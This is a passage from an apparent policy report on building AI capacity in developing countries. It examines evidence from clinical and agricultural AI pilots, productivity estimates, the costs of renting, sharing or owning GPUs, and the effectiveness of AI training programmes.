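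The model itself cost four cents a patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient in the same trial, so the savings may have covered the model's cost, though not necessarily that of the engineers and managers who kept the tool running. The United Nations report's claim that studies in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes" is too strong if "outcomes" means patients' health. The claim rests on a May 2026 preprint by Bilal Mateen and colleagues. Mateen sits on the Panel and is the last-named author of the trial that found no significant difference.

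### Is AI Consult a narrow system?

Penda's tool does one job: it checks a clinical officer's record. The underlying model can also write poems and computer code, and Penda did not train it further. Penda's tool is specialised only through its instructions, its warning thresholds and its connection to the medical record. UNIN's phrase "applications designed for specific tasks" would cover this tool as easily as X-ray software. If the Panel means the phrase that way, its contrast between frontier models and task-specific systems partly compares a component with a finished product.

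The July report has the same ambiguity. Its section on gains from "purpose-built, task-specific AI" praises a Russian health assistant that sorted patients with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for a foreign competitor. But the assistant runs on GigaChat, a general language model from the Russian bank Sber. The report's source is a trade magazine's account of tests, which is evidence of accuracy at most.

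The same section describes an experiment in Türkiye that shows how much the design around a model can matter. Nearly a thousand secondary school students practised maths with no AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a tutor that gave hints and led them through the steps. The chatbot and the tutor both ran on GPT-4. Students' scores during practice rose by 48% with the chatbot and by 127% with the tutor. When the students later took a test without AI, those who had used the chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor largely avoided this harm.

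Before it used language models, Penda had also tried a much narrower tool. In 2019 and 2020 it added reminders for some common conditions to its records, using fixed decision trees. Together with other efforts to improve quality, they helped raise the share of care that followed guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. That is a bigger change than any the language model has produced, and the reminders needed no GPU. But they covered only a few conditions. Penda wanted a general model because a clinical officer may see a rash, a broken wrist and a feverish baby in one morning, and the model could comment on all of them.

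The old reminders may also be one reason the new tool showed so little effect on patients. Agweyu and colleagues note that standards at Penda were already relatively high and that a less well-run clinic might gain more. But such a clinic might also lack the electronic records, fast connection and managers that made the tool work at Penda.

### Monsoon forecasts and farm advice

A farmer who sows after the first rain of the season can lose the seed if a dry spell follows. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted local forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks ahead, to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts combined two AI weather models, NeuralGCM from Google and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records.

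The monsoon reached the south-west coast early that year and then stalled for about three weeks. According to University of Chicago researchers who worked on the project, the forecasts had predicted the pause. Such a pause is hard to predict, but this was one event in one season. Judging the forecasts' accuracy would require comparing them with older methods across many years and districts.

The ministry had call-centre staff phone farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, and between 31% and 52% said they had adjusted their planting, mostly by changing when they prepared the land and sowed. There was no comparison group of farmers who received no message, so these figures can't show how many would have made the same changes anyway, and some may well have waited because of the weather they saw.

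A randomised trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana gives stronger evidence that farmers act on forecasts. Fiona Burlig and colleagues gave some villages a long-range forecast of the monsoon's arrival, made without the newer AI models. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. Both responses are sensible and suggest that a better forecast could be worth a lot. But the ministry's figures for 2025 don't cover harvests or income, so the benefit of the AI forecasts themselves is plausible but not yet measured.

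Saagu Baagu, a pilot in the same state run with the World Economic Forum, gave about 7,000 chilli farmers advice through a chatbot, along with soil testing, automated quality checks and a digital marketplace. The Forum reports that yields rose by 21%, pesticide use fell by 9% and selling prices rose by 8%. The pilot bundled several services, so nobody can tell how much the chatbot contributed, and the figures don't come from a randomised comparison.

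Advice alone may bring smaller gains. In 2019 Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach pooled earlier experiments in which farmers received agricultural advice by phone or similar means. Yields rose by about 4% on average, and the odds of using a recommended input rose by 22%. The advice did not require modern AI. A 4% gain can still be worth many times the cost of a text message, but a government that budgets for a 21% gain will probably get less.

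The July report puts more weight on early warning of hunger. AI-enabled platforms track food security in more than 90 countries, and agencies can use the forecasts to send cash or food before a crisis peaks. The United Nations report cites programmes in 12 countries where households ate more varied food and skipped fewer meals. Most of these benefits may come from the cash. To measure what the forecasts add, a study would have to compare early payments with the same payments made a month or two later.

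Lists of projects are even less informative. The World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026) promotes "small AI" (practical, affordable tools) and links to a repository of more than 100 uses in over 65 countries. A minister can get good ideas from it, but the number of projects doesn't show how many worked. Overall, the evidence for the Panel's claim is stronger in health than in farming, where the best-measured results mostly come from simpler technology.

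### Why savings on single tasks may not reach national output

Experiments on single tasks often find large gains. ENS-PSL (2026), a review from a Paris university, reports gains of 14% to 40%, with the largest among less experienced workers. The saving is smaller across a whole economy. For example, if an office worker spends a fifth of the week on letters and AI cuts that time by 40%, the worker saves 8% of the week. If half of all office workers save this much and office work is a third of the economy, the saving is only 1.3% of the country's work.

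Saving time adds to output only if people use the freed hours to produce something. If a permit letter takes ten minutes to write instead of an hour but then waits two weeks for a signature, the applicant gets the permit hardly any sooner. Stanford economists Christopher Tonetti and Charles Jones call steps like the signature "weak links" because the slowest steps limit what the whole process can produce.

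Firms also have to train staff, clean up records and reorganise work before they gain. Statisticians count most of this spending as a cost but don't count the new know-how as an asset, so measured productivity can stall or dip at first and rise later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Gross domestic product (GDP) can also understate health benefits, because national accounts usually value a free public service at roughly what it costs to run. If software finds tuberculosis in a patient at a government clinic a month earlier, the patient benefits at once, but GDP may not rise until that person goes back to work. If the clinic also spends less on antibiotics, its measured output could even fall. So the two halves of the Panel's finding don't conflict, and weak GDP figures don't prove that a government's health projects are failing.

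### A low estimate and a high one

The economist Daron Acemoglu published one of the best-known low estimates in 2025. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect within ten years by the average saving on those tasks. He started with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, that AI could do or help with, and assumed it would pay to use AI for 23% of these within the decade. That leaves 4.6%. Early experiments suggested savings of 27% on labour, which makes up about 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by 15.4%. The gain is

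0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071

or 0.71% over the whole decade. This is a gain in total factor productivity, which means the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Because the estimate is a product, it's very sensitive to its inputs. If both numbers were twice as large, the gain would be four times as large, at 2.8%.

Goldman Sachs published a much higher estimate in 2023. It expected AI to raise world GDP by 7% and annual productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for a decade.

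| | Acemoglu | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Productivity up by at most 0.71% in ten years | World GDP up by 7% over a decade |
| Work affected | 4.6% of tasks by value | Up to a quarter of work in the US and Europe |
| Speed of adoption | Worthwhile for under a quarter of suitable tasks within ten years | The decade starts once adoption is widespread |
| Displaced workers | Little gain from new kinds of work | Most find other productive jobs |

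Part of the tenfold gap comes from definitions, because GDP also grows when firms invest in more machines. Most of it comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will affect and how soon. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) similarly finds that disagreement in the wider literature mostly reflects differing assumptions.

Both estimates also rest on what AI could do around 2023. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extend Acemoglu's approach to seven rich countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, using ratings of whether AI can make each task significantly faster. Even their more generous ratings assume 2023 language models with extra software built around them. AI can now do much longer and harder work, so Acemoglu's 4.6% looks low for what AI can do, though it could still be about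 right for what firms will change by the early 2030s.

Some economists expect far more. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review by New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, Jones predicts that AI could affect growth ten times as much as the internet did, because it speeds up the discovery of new ideas. The July report mentions a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold while wages collapse. The range, from under 1% to 900%, is too wide for a government to plan a budget around.

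### The evidence from 2026

Digital Watch's *AI productivity gap reveals critical enterprise adoption challenges* describes a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% used AI, but nearly nine in ten had seen no significant effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. For much of that time, few firms used AI seriously and the models were much weaker, so the results may soon look different. ENS-PSL's May review reports early signs that a gain may be starting to appear in national figures.

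According to the United Nations report, leading AI developers were earning about $73 billion a year by mid-2026, more than thirty times their revenue in 2023. Spending on that scale suggests that customers find AI useful, but the world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year. Even if customers got ten dollars of value for every dollar they paid, the total would be less than 1% of world output.

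The July report cites a large survey of economists and other experts in which the median forecast for the United States is 1.2% a year by 2030, but the report is inconsistent about what this figure measures. The main text describes it as AI's contribution to productivity growth, while a footnote describes it as productivity growth as a whole. American productivity would grow without AI too, so if the footnote is right, the experts expect AI to add only part of that 1.2%.

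Nearly all of this evidence comes from rich countries, and mostly from large firms and office work. A farm worker paid in cash has fewer tasks that a chatbot can speed up. The Panel's word "uncertain" is fair for the United States in 2026 and even more so for Malawi, but a government would be mistaken to read it as "small", because the gains could be very large.

### Better general models and the life of a narrow system

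General models are improving so fast that a narrow system may be out of date by the time it is ready. The July report cites a finding that the length of the software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 35 to 500 times as long over a three-year project. Progress in reading X-rays may be slower, but a health ministry that spends three years building its own X-ray program has reason to worry that a general model will do the same job better and do many other jobs too.

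This objection is largely right for work that consists mostly of text. Penda got useful results without training a model, and Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that any suitable model can replace GPT-4o. If Penda had trained its own small model on clinical notes in 2024, it would probably have abandoned that model by now.

But much of AI Consult's success came from work outside the model. In early tests, the tool gave red warnings for gaps in a patient's history that Penda's officers did not have time to fill, and it called for tests the clinics couldn't do. Staff had to rewrite the instructions, change the thresholds and work out exactly when a warning was still useful. These changes can carry over to a better model, though Penda would have to check them again.

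A better model also has to be tested on local patients. The accuracy of tuberculosis software depends on how common HIV is and how many patients have had tuberculosis before, because both change what the lungs look like. For this reason, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) tested commercial programs on people from a South African survey before modelling how the programs would perform in use, in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*. A general model that reads X-rays would need the same test, using the same collection of images with confirmed diagnoses. None of the field studies described here compares a narrow system with a general one on the same patients, so for now a ministry would have to make that comparison itself.

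The newest model isn't always the best choice either. Penda preferred GPT-4o to models that reason for longer before they answer, because officers needed the warning before they sent the patient to the pharmacy. At four cents a patient, Penda's thousand visits a day cost about $15,000 a year, but a country with 50 million clinic visits a year would pay $2 million for each year the service runs. An X-ray program on a clinic's own computer can cost very little per image once the clinic has paid for it.

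Regulators also know how to test and approve a fixed version of a program that turns one kind of image into one score. A general model may change every few months and can answer questions nobody planned for, which makes it much harder to approve for diagnosis. A ministry that already has a working X-ray program therefore doesn't need to replace it each time a stronger general model appears. It can test the new model on its few hundred confirmed cases, and switch if the results are clearly better and it can keep paying the price.

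## Computing power: renting, sharing and owning

Much of the price of an AI service covers the chips that run it. Xinhua reports that the Panel says countries need "appropriate compute", and UNIN lists shared computing among the brief's practical examples. Neither says how much is appropriate. The amount depends on the job, and the largest jobs need more than 100,000 times as many chips as the smallest.

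### What different jobs need

A small model with 8 billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes after compression, so it can run on an ordinary laptop, slowly but well enough for one person. Adapting the same model to a local language takes about a week on one data-centre GPU, as in the earlier example.

Running a chatbot for the public takes more computing power. Suppose ten million people each ask two questions a day and get replies of 500 tokens. The service has to generate 10 billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second. If one GPU can generate 2,000 tokens a second by answering many people at once, the service needs about 60 GPUs on average. Use varies through the day, so it might need 180 GPUs in the busiest hours. A much larger model could need several times as many.

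Training a frontier model takes far more computing power. In March 2025 the leading known cluster was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion and needed as much power as 250,000 households, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They projected that the leading cluster of mid-2026 would cost twice as much. The chatbot for ten million people would need less than a thousandth as many chips as Colossus, so a country that doesn't intend to train a frontier model can avoid most of the competition for compute.

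### Where the chips are

In its July report, the Panel says that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. The figures come from Pilz and colleagues, who searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources. They counted a system if it stood on a single campus, used chips suited to AI and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it began operating. They added up the chips' maximum theoretical speed, whether or not the chips were in use.

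By early 2025, 1% of the leading system's computing power equaled about 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so a new national cluster of 500 would not have been counted. Including such clusters would hardly change the world shares, but it would distinguish countries with a few hundred chips from countries with none. That difference matters more to a health ministry than the gap between China and the United States.

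The count also missed most of the large systems. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. They consider the country shares reliable because they checked them against other data, but warn that one more system could shift the distribution. The Chinese figure is the least certain, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat it as a lower bound. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset.

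A newer estimate uses customs records to track the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. This estimate's method differs too much from the earlier one's for a comparison to show that other countries are catching up. Smuggling also complicates these counts. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute.

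These figures don't show who can use the chips. A researcher in Nairobi can rent a GPU in Virginia, and according to Epoch AI, most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they use either. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. For most countries, the practical questions are what these companies charge and whether the companies or their government might deny a customer access.

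### Renting, sharing and owning in practice

A ministry that rents computing power from a company pays almost nothing upfront. An engineer can open an account, choose a machine and start work within minutes if the company has one free. The company supplies the building, the electricity and the people who replace broken parts, so the ministry needs only staff who can run the model. Large blocks of chips are harder to get, and the ministry may need to reserve them months ahead.

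With a shared cluster, several universities or governments split the cost of buying the machines, and one of them usually hosts them. Users apply for time, wait for a decision and then join a queue. The partners don't each need a cooling engineer, but somebody has to decide whose work goes first. The partners also have to agree on who pays when electricity prices rise and what happens if one of them stops paying.

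A government that buys its own hardware pays nearly all of the cost at the start. Writing a tender, waiting for delivery and preparing a room with enough power and cooling can easily take a year. A GPU with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.1 kilowatts, so a hundred of them need about 110 kilowatts around the clock. Where the grid fails every afternoon, the government also needs batteries or a generator.

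Owning the machines gives a government the most legal control over its data, but their location alone doesn't determine who controls the data. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American courts can order American cloud companies to hand over customers' data even if it is stored abroad. A ministry that rents from such a company may therefore be exposed to American law even if the data centre is in the ministry's own country. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue more generally in *AI supply chain country report* that a government doesn't control an activity just because it takes place on its territory or the company behind it is headquartered there. A shared cluster in a neighbouring country raises the same problem, so the partners should agree which courts can demand patient records before anyone uploads them.

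### When owning is cheaper

Suppose one GPU costs $40,000 over four years: $30,000 for the chip and its share of the server and network, $4,000 for electricity, $4,000 for the building and repairs, and $2,000 for staff. Each hour of use costs $1.14 if the GPU is busy for all 35,040 hours of those four years, and $3.81 if it is busy 30% of the time.

Suppose renting a similar GPU costs $2.50 an hour. This is more than the $2 in the earlier examples, to allow for the tight market of 2026. The share of the time an owned GPU has to be busy to match that price is

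40,000 ÷ (35,040 × 2.50) = 0.46

or 46%. A department that uses its GPU only during a 40-hour working week reaches 24%, so it should rent.

The answer changes a good deal with local conditions:

| Situation | Cost per GPU over four years | Rental price per hour | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $40,000 | $2.50 | 46% |
| Electricity costs three times as much | $48,000 | $2.50 | 55% |
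| Two full-time engineers look after only eight GPUs | $78,000 | $2.50 | 89% |
| Hardware costs 30% more | $49,000 | $2.50 | 56% |
| Hardware and rental both cost 30% more | $49,000 | $3.25 | 43% |

The engineers in the third case earn $40,000 a year each. Their combined pay comes to $40,000 per GPU if they look after eight GPUs, but only $3,200 if they look after a hundred. A very small cluster is therefore the worst size to own, although it is the easiest to get a budget committee to approve.

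The last two rows matter because a shortage has been pushing up hardware prices. AI chips need a lot of fast memory, and memory is scarce in 2026. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites an estimate by the market research company IDC that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available capacity. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts the price of an AI chip in the tens of thousands of dollars and finds that demand still exceeds supply. A shortage makes buying more expensive, but it doesn't necessarily favour renting, because cloud companies also pay more for hardware and can raise their prices. A country that already owns machines is protected from these increases while the machines last.

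Owners take the opposite risk, that prices will fall. If better chips arrive and the rental price drops from $2.50 to $1.50 after two years, the average over four years is $2, and the break-even point rises to 57%. Buying is partly a bet on the rental market, and a finance ministry has no particular reason to understand that market better than a cloud provider such as Amazon does.

The comparison also assumes that a renter can switch the GPU off. A chatbot has to answer at any hour, so a ministry that reserves a GPU for it pays $2.50 even when nobody is using it. In that case owning can be cheaper than renting at any level of use, but paying by the token may be cheaper than both. The small island described earlier would pay $27,000 a year for its chatbot by the token, compared with $156,000 a year for eight owned GPUs and two engineers.

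### Owning part and renting the rest

A larger country can combine owning and renting. Suppose the chatbot for ten million people needs 180 GPUs for four hours a day, 50 for another twelve hours and 15 for eight hours overnight, an average of 60. If the government owns 180, it pays $1.8 million a year, and the machines are busy a third of the time. If it rents exactly what it needs each hour, it pays about $1.3 million. If it owns 50 and rents the other 130 for the four busiest hours, it pays about $975,000.

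The combination is cheaper because each of the first 50 GPUs is busy at least two-thirds of the time, well above the break-even point, while the others would be idle for 20 hours a day. At night, 35 of the owned GPUs are free for eight hours, which gives researchers 280 GPU-hours, more than enough for the adaptation run in the earlier example. But the plan relies on finding 130 GPUs to rent every evening, and in a tight market a provider may insist on a longer contract. The plan would also send citizens' questions to rented machines at the busiest time of day.

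### What sharing saves

Sharing helps most when each user needs a lot of compute occasionally. Suppose ten universities each need eight GPUs for a tenth of the time. If each buys its own, the 80 GPUs cost $3.2 million in total, or $11.42 per GPU-hour used. If they buy 16 together for $640,000, the machines can do the same work while busy half the time, and each GPU-hour used costs $2.28, slightly less than renting.

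If the universities need the shared machines at random times, three or more will want them at once about 7% of the time, and somebody will have to wait. In practice, their needs tend to bunch together, because researchers share conference deadlines and students share exam dates. Pooling works better among users with different timetables, such as a weather service, a university and a tax office.

Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* describes a workshop that looked for lessons in Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Buying GPUs together could get small countries a better price. But unused GPU hours can't be stored the way vaccines can, so a compute alliance would have to schedule the use of GPUs as well as buy them. So would the regional GPU pools proposed at the Bridgetown summit.

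### India's subsidised GPUs

Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies offer GPUs in Indian data centres through a public portal, and the Indian government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill instead of buying the chips itself. Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies can apply. By late 2025 companies had signed up more than 38,000 GPUs, compared with an original target of 10,000. The subsidised price is about ₹65 (roughly 72 cents) an hour, while a GPU that the user owned would cost $1.14 an hour in the example above, even if it were always busy. An eligible user therefore has little financial reason to own one.

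The number of GPUs on offer doesn't show how many are in use. The total GPU-hours that users pay for each month would be a much better measure of the scheme. One known large user is Sarvam, a Bangalore start-up that the government chose in 2025 to build an Indian language model. It was allotted 4,096 H100s for six months, more than a tenth of the total, and presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

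If ₹65 is 60% of the full price, the subsidy is about ₹43 an hour. At that rate, the Mission's whole compute budget of ₹4,563 crore would cover about 1.05 billion GPU-hours, enough to keep 38,000 GPUs busy 63% of the time for five years. If demand falls short, the companies bear most of the cost of the idle machines, and the government can spend the unused subsidy on something else. This is an advantage over buying a national cluster, but the arrangement depends on companies being willing to buy thousands of GPUs in the hope of finding customers. India has such companies, and Malawi probably doesn't.

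### Europe's shared supercomputer

Small countries can own part of a large supercomputer, as they do with LUMI in the Finnish town of Kajaani. It opened in 2022 with nearly 12,000 GPUs from the American company AMD. The EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, paid for about half of it, and a group of countries led by Finland paid for the rest. The total budget, including running costs, was just over €200 million, or about €17,000 per GPU. EuroHPC gives out half of the computing time, and the countries divide the other half according to what they paid. As members of the group, Iceland and Estonia are guaranteed time on a machine that neither would sensibly build alone.

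Researchers can apply to use LUMI free of charge for open research. A Finnish team used 512 of its GPUs to train Poro, an open language model for Finnish and English with 34 billion parameters. EuroHPC has since set up the AI Factories programme, which also gives start-ups and small companies free time on its supercomputers and has a fast track for smaller requests.

The low price comes with drawbacks. Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, so teams on LUMI have had to adapt some of their programs. Grants of computing time also end, so a government could train a model on a machine like LUMI but would need somewhere else to run a chatbot that has to answer citizens every day.

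### The case for domestic compute

In its July report, the Panel gives "autonomy, leverage and national security" as three reasons for having AI compute within a country's borders. It says countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing skilled people and influence over standards. It also warns of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", a warning made more credible by the sudden loss of Anthropic's two models in June 2026.

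Autonomy is the best of these arguments for a small country. A government that owns 50 GPUs can still run its hospital software and a modest chatbot if a foreign cloud company closes its account. The protection is temporary, because the chips will eventually need replacing. The same report says that one company holds at least 80% of the world market in each of AI chip design (Nvidia), leading-edge chip production (TSMC in Taiwan) and the most advanced machines for making chips (ASML in the Netherlands). Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could block supplies to foreign projects that threatened its lead. It has less reason to block 50 GPUs for a health ministry, but export rules don't always distinguish between the two.

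Leverage is a much weaker reason to own computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power, which is plausible for countries that can build on the scale of Colossus. But world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued, a country that kept the same machines for four years would see its share of the world total shrink by a factor of nearly 120, so owning them would give a small state little bargaining power.

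The main argument against domestic compute is that the money could be spent on other things. In the basic example, a cluster of 500 GPUs costs $20 million over four years. At 15% use, each GPU-hour used costs $7.61, and the government could have rented the same hours for about $6.6 million. The remaining $13.4 million would pay for about 55,000 hours of recorded speech at the price of African Next Voices. Ministers also find it hard to admit that machines are idle, so the government may keep paying for them long after it should have stopped.

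Autonomy can still justify some idle time, just as a hospital keeps a backup generator. A government that wants this protection should list the services that must survive a cut-off, work out how many GPUs they need and buy that number, even if renting would be slightly cheaper. For a small country, a few machines may be enough. Any further purchase should pass the 46% test, using the country's own prices and a realistic estimate of use, preferably based on a year of renting.

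## Skills, working practices and institutions

A government can rent a GPU within minutes but may need years to find people who can use it well. The Panel therefore says that counts of chips, models and trainees miss much of what makes up AI capacity. According to the preliminary United Nations report of July, standard measures of AI capacity cover investments, training programmes and institutions, but not whether people have become more capable or whether their organisations let them use what they know. Ministries understandably prefer the simple counts, because they already know how many certificates they issued but would need a follow-up study to find out whether anyone now gets a permit sooner.

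### From a course to a better service

Suppose a government enrols 10,000 civil servants in an AI course. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol | 10,000 | |
| Finish the course | 6,000 | 60% |
| Still use the skill six months later | 2,400 | 40% |
| Work in an office that has changed its procedures | 600 | 25% |
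| Work in an office whose service has improved | 300 | 50% |

The government will probably announce that it has trained 10,000 people. Some dropped out because the course was in English or took up their evenings. Others finished it and went back to an office with no AI account, or to a manager who forbids using AI. Many of those who do use AI write their letters faster, but the letters still need the same three signatures. In some offices that dropped the signatures, staff now spend the time they saved correcting the AI's mistakes.

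Doubling enrolment would add 300 people at the end of the chain but require 10,000 more training places. Doubling the share of offices that change their procedures, from 25% to 50%, would also add 300, with no extra training. Somebody would still have to persuade managers and perhaps amend a law, but a government that counts only trainees will overlook this option.

The July report compares this with electricity, which reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. A smaller example comes from Thailand, where Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied clinics using software to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to assess, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. The clinics then had to send those patients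 to a specialist on another day. A darker room and a better camera might have helped more than further AI training for the nurses.

In India, similar software has helped to screen more than 600,000 people, according to the United Nations report. The software mainly identifies people who are going blind, and the Panel attributes the sight saved partly to an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment.

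### Four kinds of expertise

Everyday users need to know when to trust an answer. The July report warns that people may ignore a helpful system, believe an unreliable one, or use a general chatbot where a narrower tool would be safer. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp and found no effect on average performance. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by roughly 15%, while those who had been struggling did roughly 8% worse. The difference may lie in which problems the owners brought to the adviser and which suggestions they followed, and a two-hour lesson on writing prompts doesn't teach people how to make those choices.

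Engineers connect a model to a ministry's records, adapt it and repair it when it fails. A small country needs only a few engineers, but they must be skilled. It may need fewer than it once did, because AI can now do much of the programming. According to the July report, which cites Google, AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. A ministry still needs someone who can tell whether AI-written code is safe to run on patients' records.

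The officials who buy and regulate AI need to write clear requirements and notice when a contract lets the supplier change the product at will, though they don't need to know how to program. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to understand rapid change in AI, according to the July report. The UN Secretary-General's report *Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that policymakers in developing countries may know little about how researchers use AI, which makes it hard to set clear goals for regulation. Brazil and Kenya have set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision before the full rules apply, and regulators can learn as much from these trials as the companies do.

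Evaluators test whether a system works. They include native speakers, subject experts such as midwives or pension officers, and someone who understands margins of error. They should not report to the official who chose the product, because that official has a reason to hope for a good result.

A national total of "people trained in AI" adds all kinds of training together. By that measure, a country with 50,000 certificates from a beginners' course and nobody who can read a test report ranks far above a country with 500 certificates and ten good evaluators, even though the second country is much better equipped to buy an AI system for its hospitals.

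### What training programmes report

Finland ran one of the first national AI courses for everyday users. The University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor opened Elements of AI, a free online course, in May 2018. They aimed to teach the basics to 1% of Finland's population, about 55,000 people. Politico reported that by mid-December more than 10,500 people had finished, at least 4,000 of them outside Finland. That leaves about 6,500 in Finland, or 12% of the target after seven months. The course later spread across Europe and beyond, and by 2023 more than a million people had signed up.

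Sign-ups for a free course can greatly overstate how many people finish it. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente studied the online courses of Harvard and MIT and found that only about 3% of participants completed them in 2017–18, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a certificate. Finland's enrolment and completion figures don't show what graduates did differently at work. The course may still have been worthwhile simply because it helped voters follow a debate about AI.

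AI Singapore, which also develops the SEA-LION models, runs a programme that pays apprentice engineers to spend about nine months studying and then building a system for a real organisation. Several hundred have graduated since 2017, and AI Singapore says that more than 90% found work in AI. That employment rate is closer to a measure of results than the number of graduates is, but the apprentices had to pass a demanding selection, and many would probably have found such jobs anyway. The programme also contributes only a small part of the 15,000 AI specialists that the government set as a target in 2023.

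Training programmes often look much less effective when trainees are compared with a similar group who were not offered training. The economist David McKenzie reviewed such studies of vocational training in developing countries in 2017 and found that, for every 100 people offered a place, fewer than three got a job they would not otherwise have got. AI skills may be worth more than the skills those courses taught, but a government should not assume so.

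India's programme is at an earlier stage. The IndiaAI Mission set aside about ₹883 crore for skills, more than four times its budget for datasets, and planned to support 13,500 students from undergraduate to doctoral level. By July 2025, sixteen months after the cabinet approved the mission, just over 200 had received fellowships, or 1.5% of the target. This figure counts students who have started, so it doesn't yet measure what they achieved. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, of the country's IT ministry, has since announced plans to teach AI in all university courses. This will require many lecturers who understand both AI and another subject, such as civil engineering.

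The United Nations report says that about a third of teachers were using AI in 2024, and that the most common reason others gave for not using it was a lack of knowledge and skills. But it finds that existing frameworks for teaching AI literacy focus too much on technical matters. It says few have had a rigorous, independent evaluation, so a minister could spend a lot on a school curriculum before anyone knows whether it works.

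### When trained people leave

Trained people can move abroad, and the best often do. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Only about a fifth of those with a first degree from India were still there, up from almost none in 2019. Among the top researchers from all countries, 42% worked abroad, down from 55% in 2019.

These are elite researchers, but a ministry mostly needs people who can keep a clinic's software running. For small countries, figures on all graduates may be a better guide. Frédéric Docquier and Abdeslam Marfouk estimated that in 2000 about 89% of Guyana's graduates and 85% of Jamaica's lived in rich countries. The figures are old, but if the island state described earlier loses engineers at a similar rate, it will have to train seven or more to keep one.

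An engineer can also leave the government without leaving the country, by working remotely for a foreign company. Suppose training an engineer costs the ministry $30,000. That is $15,000 per year of service if the engineer stays two years, and $7,500 if the engineer stays four. The ministry could therefore pay up to $7,500 a year extra to keep the engineer for four years instead of two and be no worse off, even before counting the disruption when someone leaves. Civil service pay scales often forbid such extra pay, though they don't limit spending on training.

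Emigration has benefits too. When the United States offered more visas to foreign nurses in the 2000s, many Filipinos trained as nurses in the hope of leaving. Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides found that about nine more qualified for each one who left. Something similar might happen with AI, since students anywhere can see what the best engineers earn. But private nursing colleges in the Philippines expanded quickly, and a university can't easily do the same with its AI courses if the people who would teach them are leaving.

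Better jobs and clear career paths can reduce the risk that skilled people emigrate, according to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The July report also suggests regional residencies and doctorates shared between two universities. A shared doctorate is promising for a small country because the student can use a strong laboratory without moving abroad for four years, though some students will use it as an easier way to emigrate.

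### One purchase from start to finish

Institutions matter most when a government has to make a decision and deal with the consequences. Suppose the island's health ministry wants the X-ray program for its eight clinics. The clinics take 12,000 chest X-rays a year, and 120 of the patients have tuberculosis.

The ministry should define the need before it talks to any supplier. Staff should be able to measure whether a requirement has been met, so "The radiologist should see every suspicious image within two days" is better than "We need AI for X-rays." They should also measure the present wait so they can tell later whether the program shortened it. They may find that hiring a second radiologist, or sending images to one abroad, would solve the problem more simply.

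The contract then has to cover what happens after the sale. The supplier should give notice before any update and let the ministry keep using the version it has tested until it has tested the new one. The ministry needs access to every score the program produces, the right to publish its own test results, and a way to export its data if it changes supplier. The contract should also forbid the supplier from training other products on patients' images unless the ministry agrees. A small buyer won't get all of this, but a group of neighbouring countries with one standard contract would probably get more.

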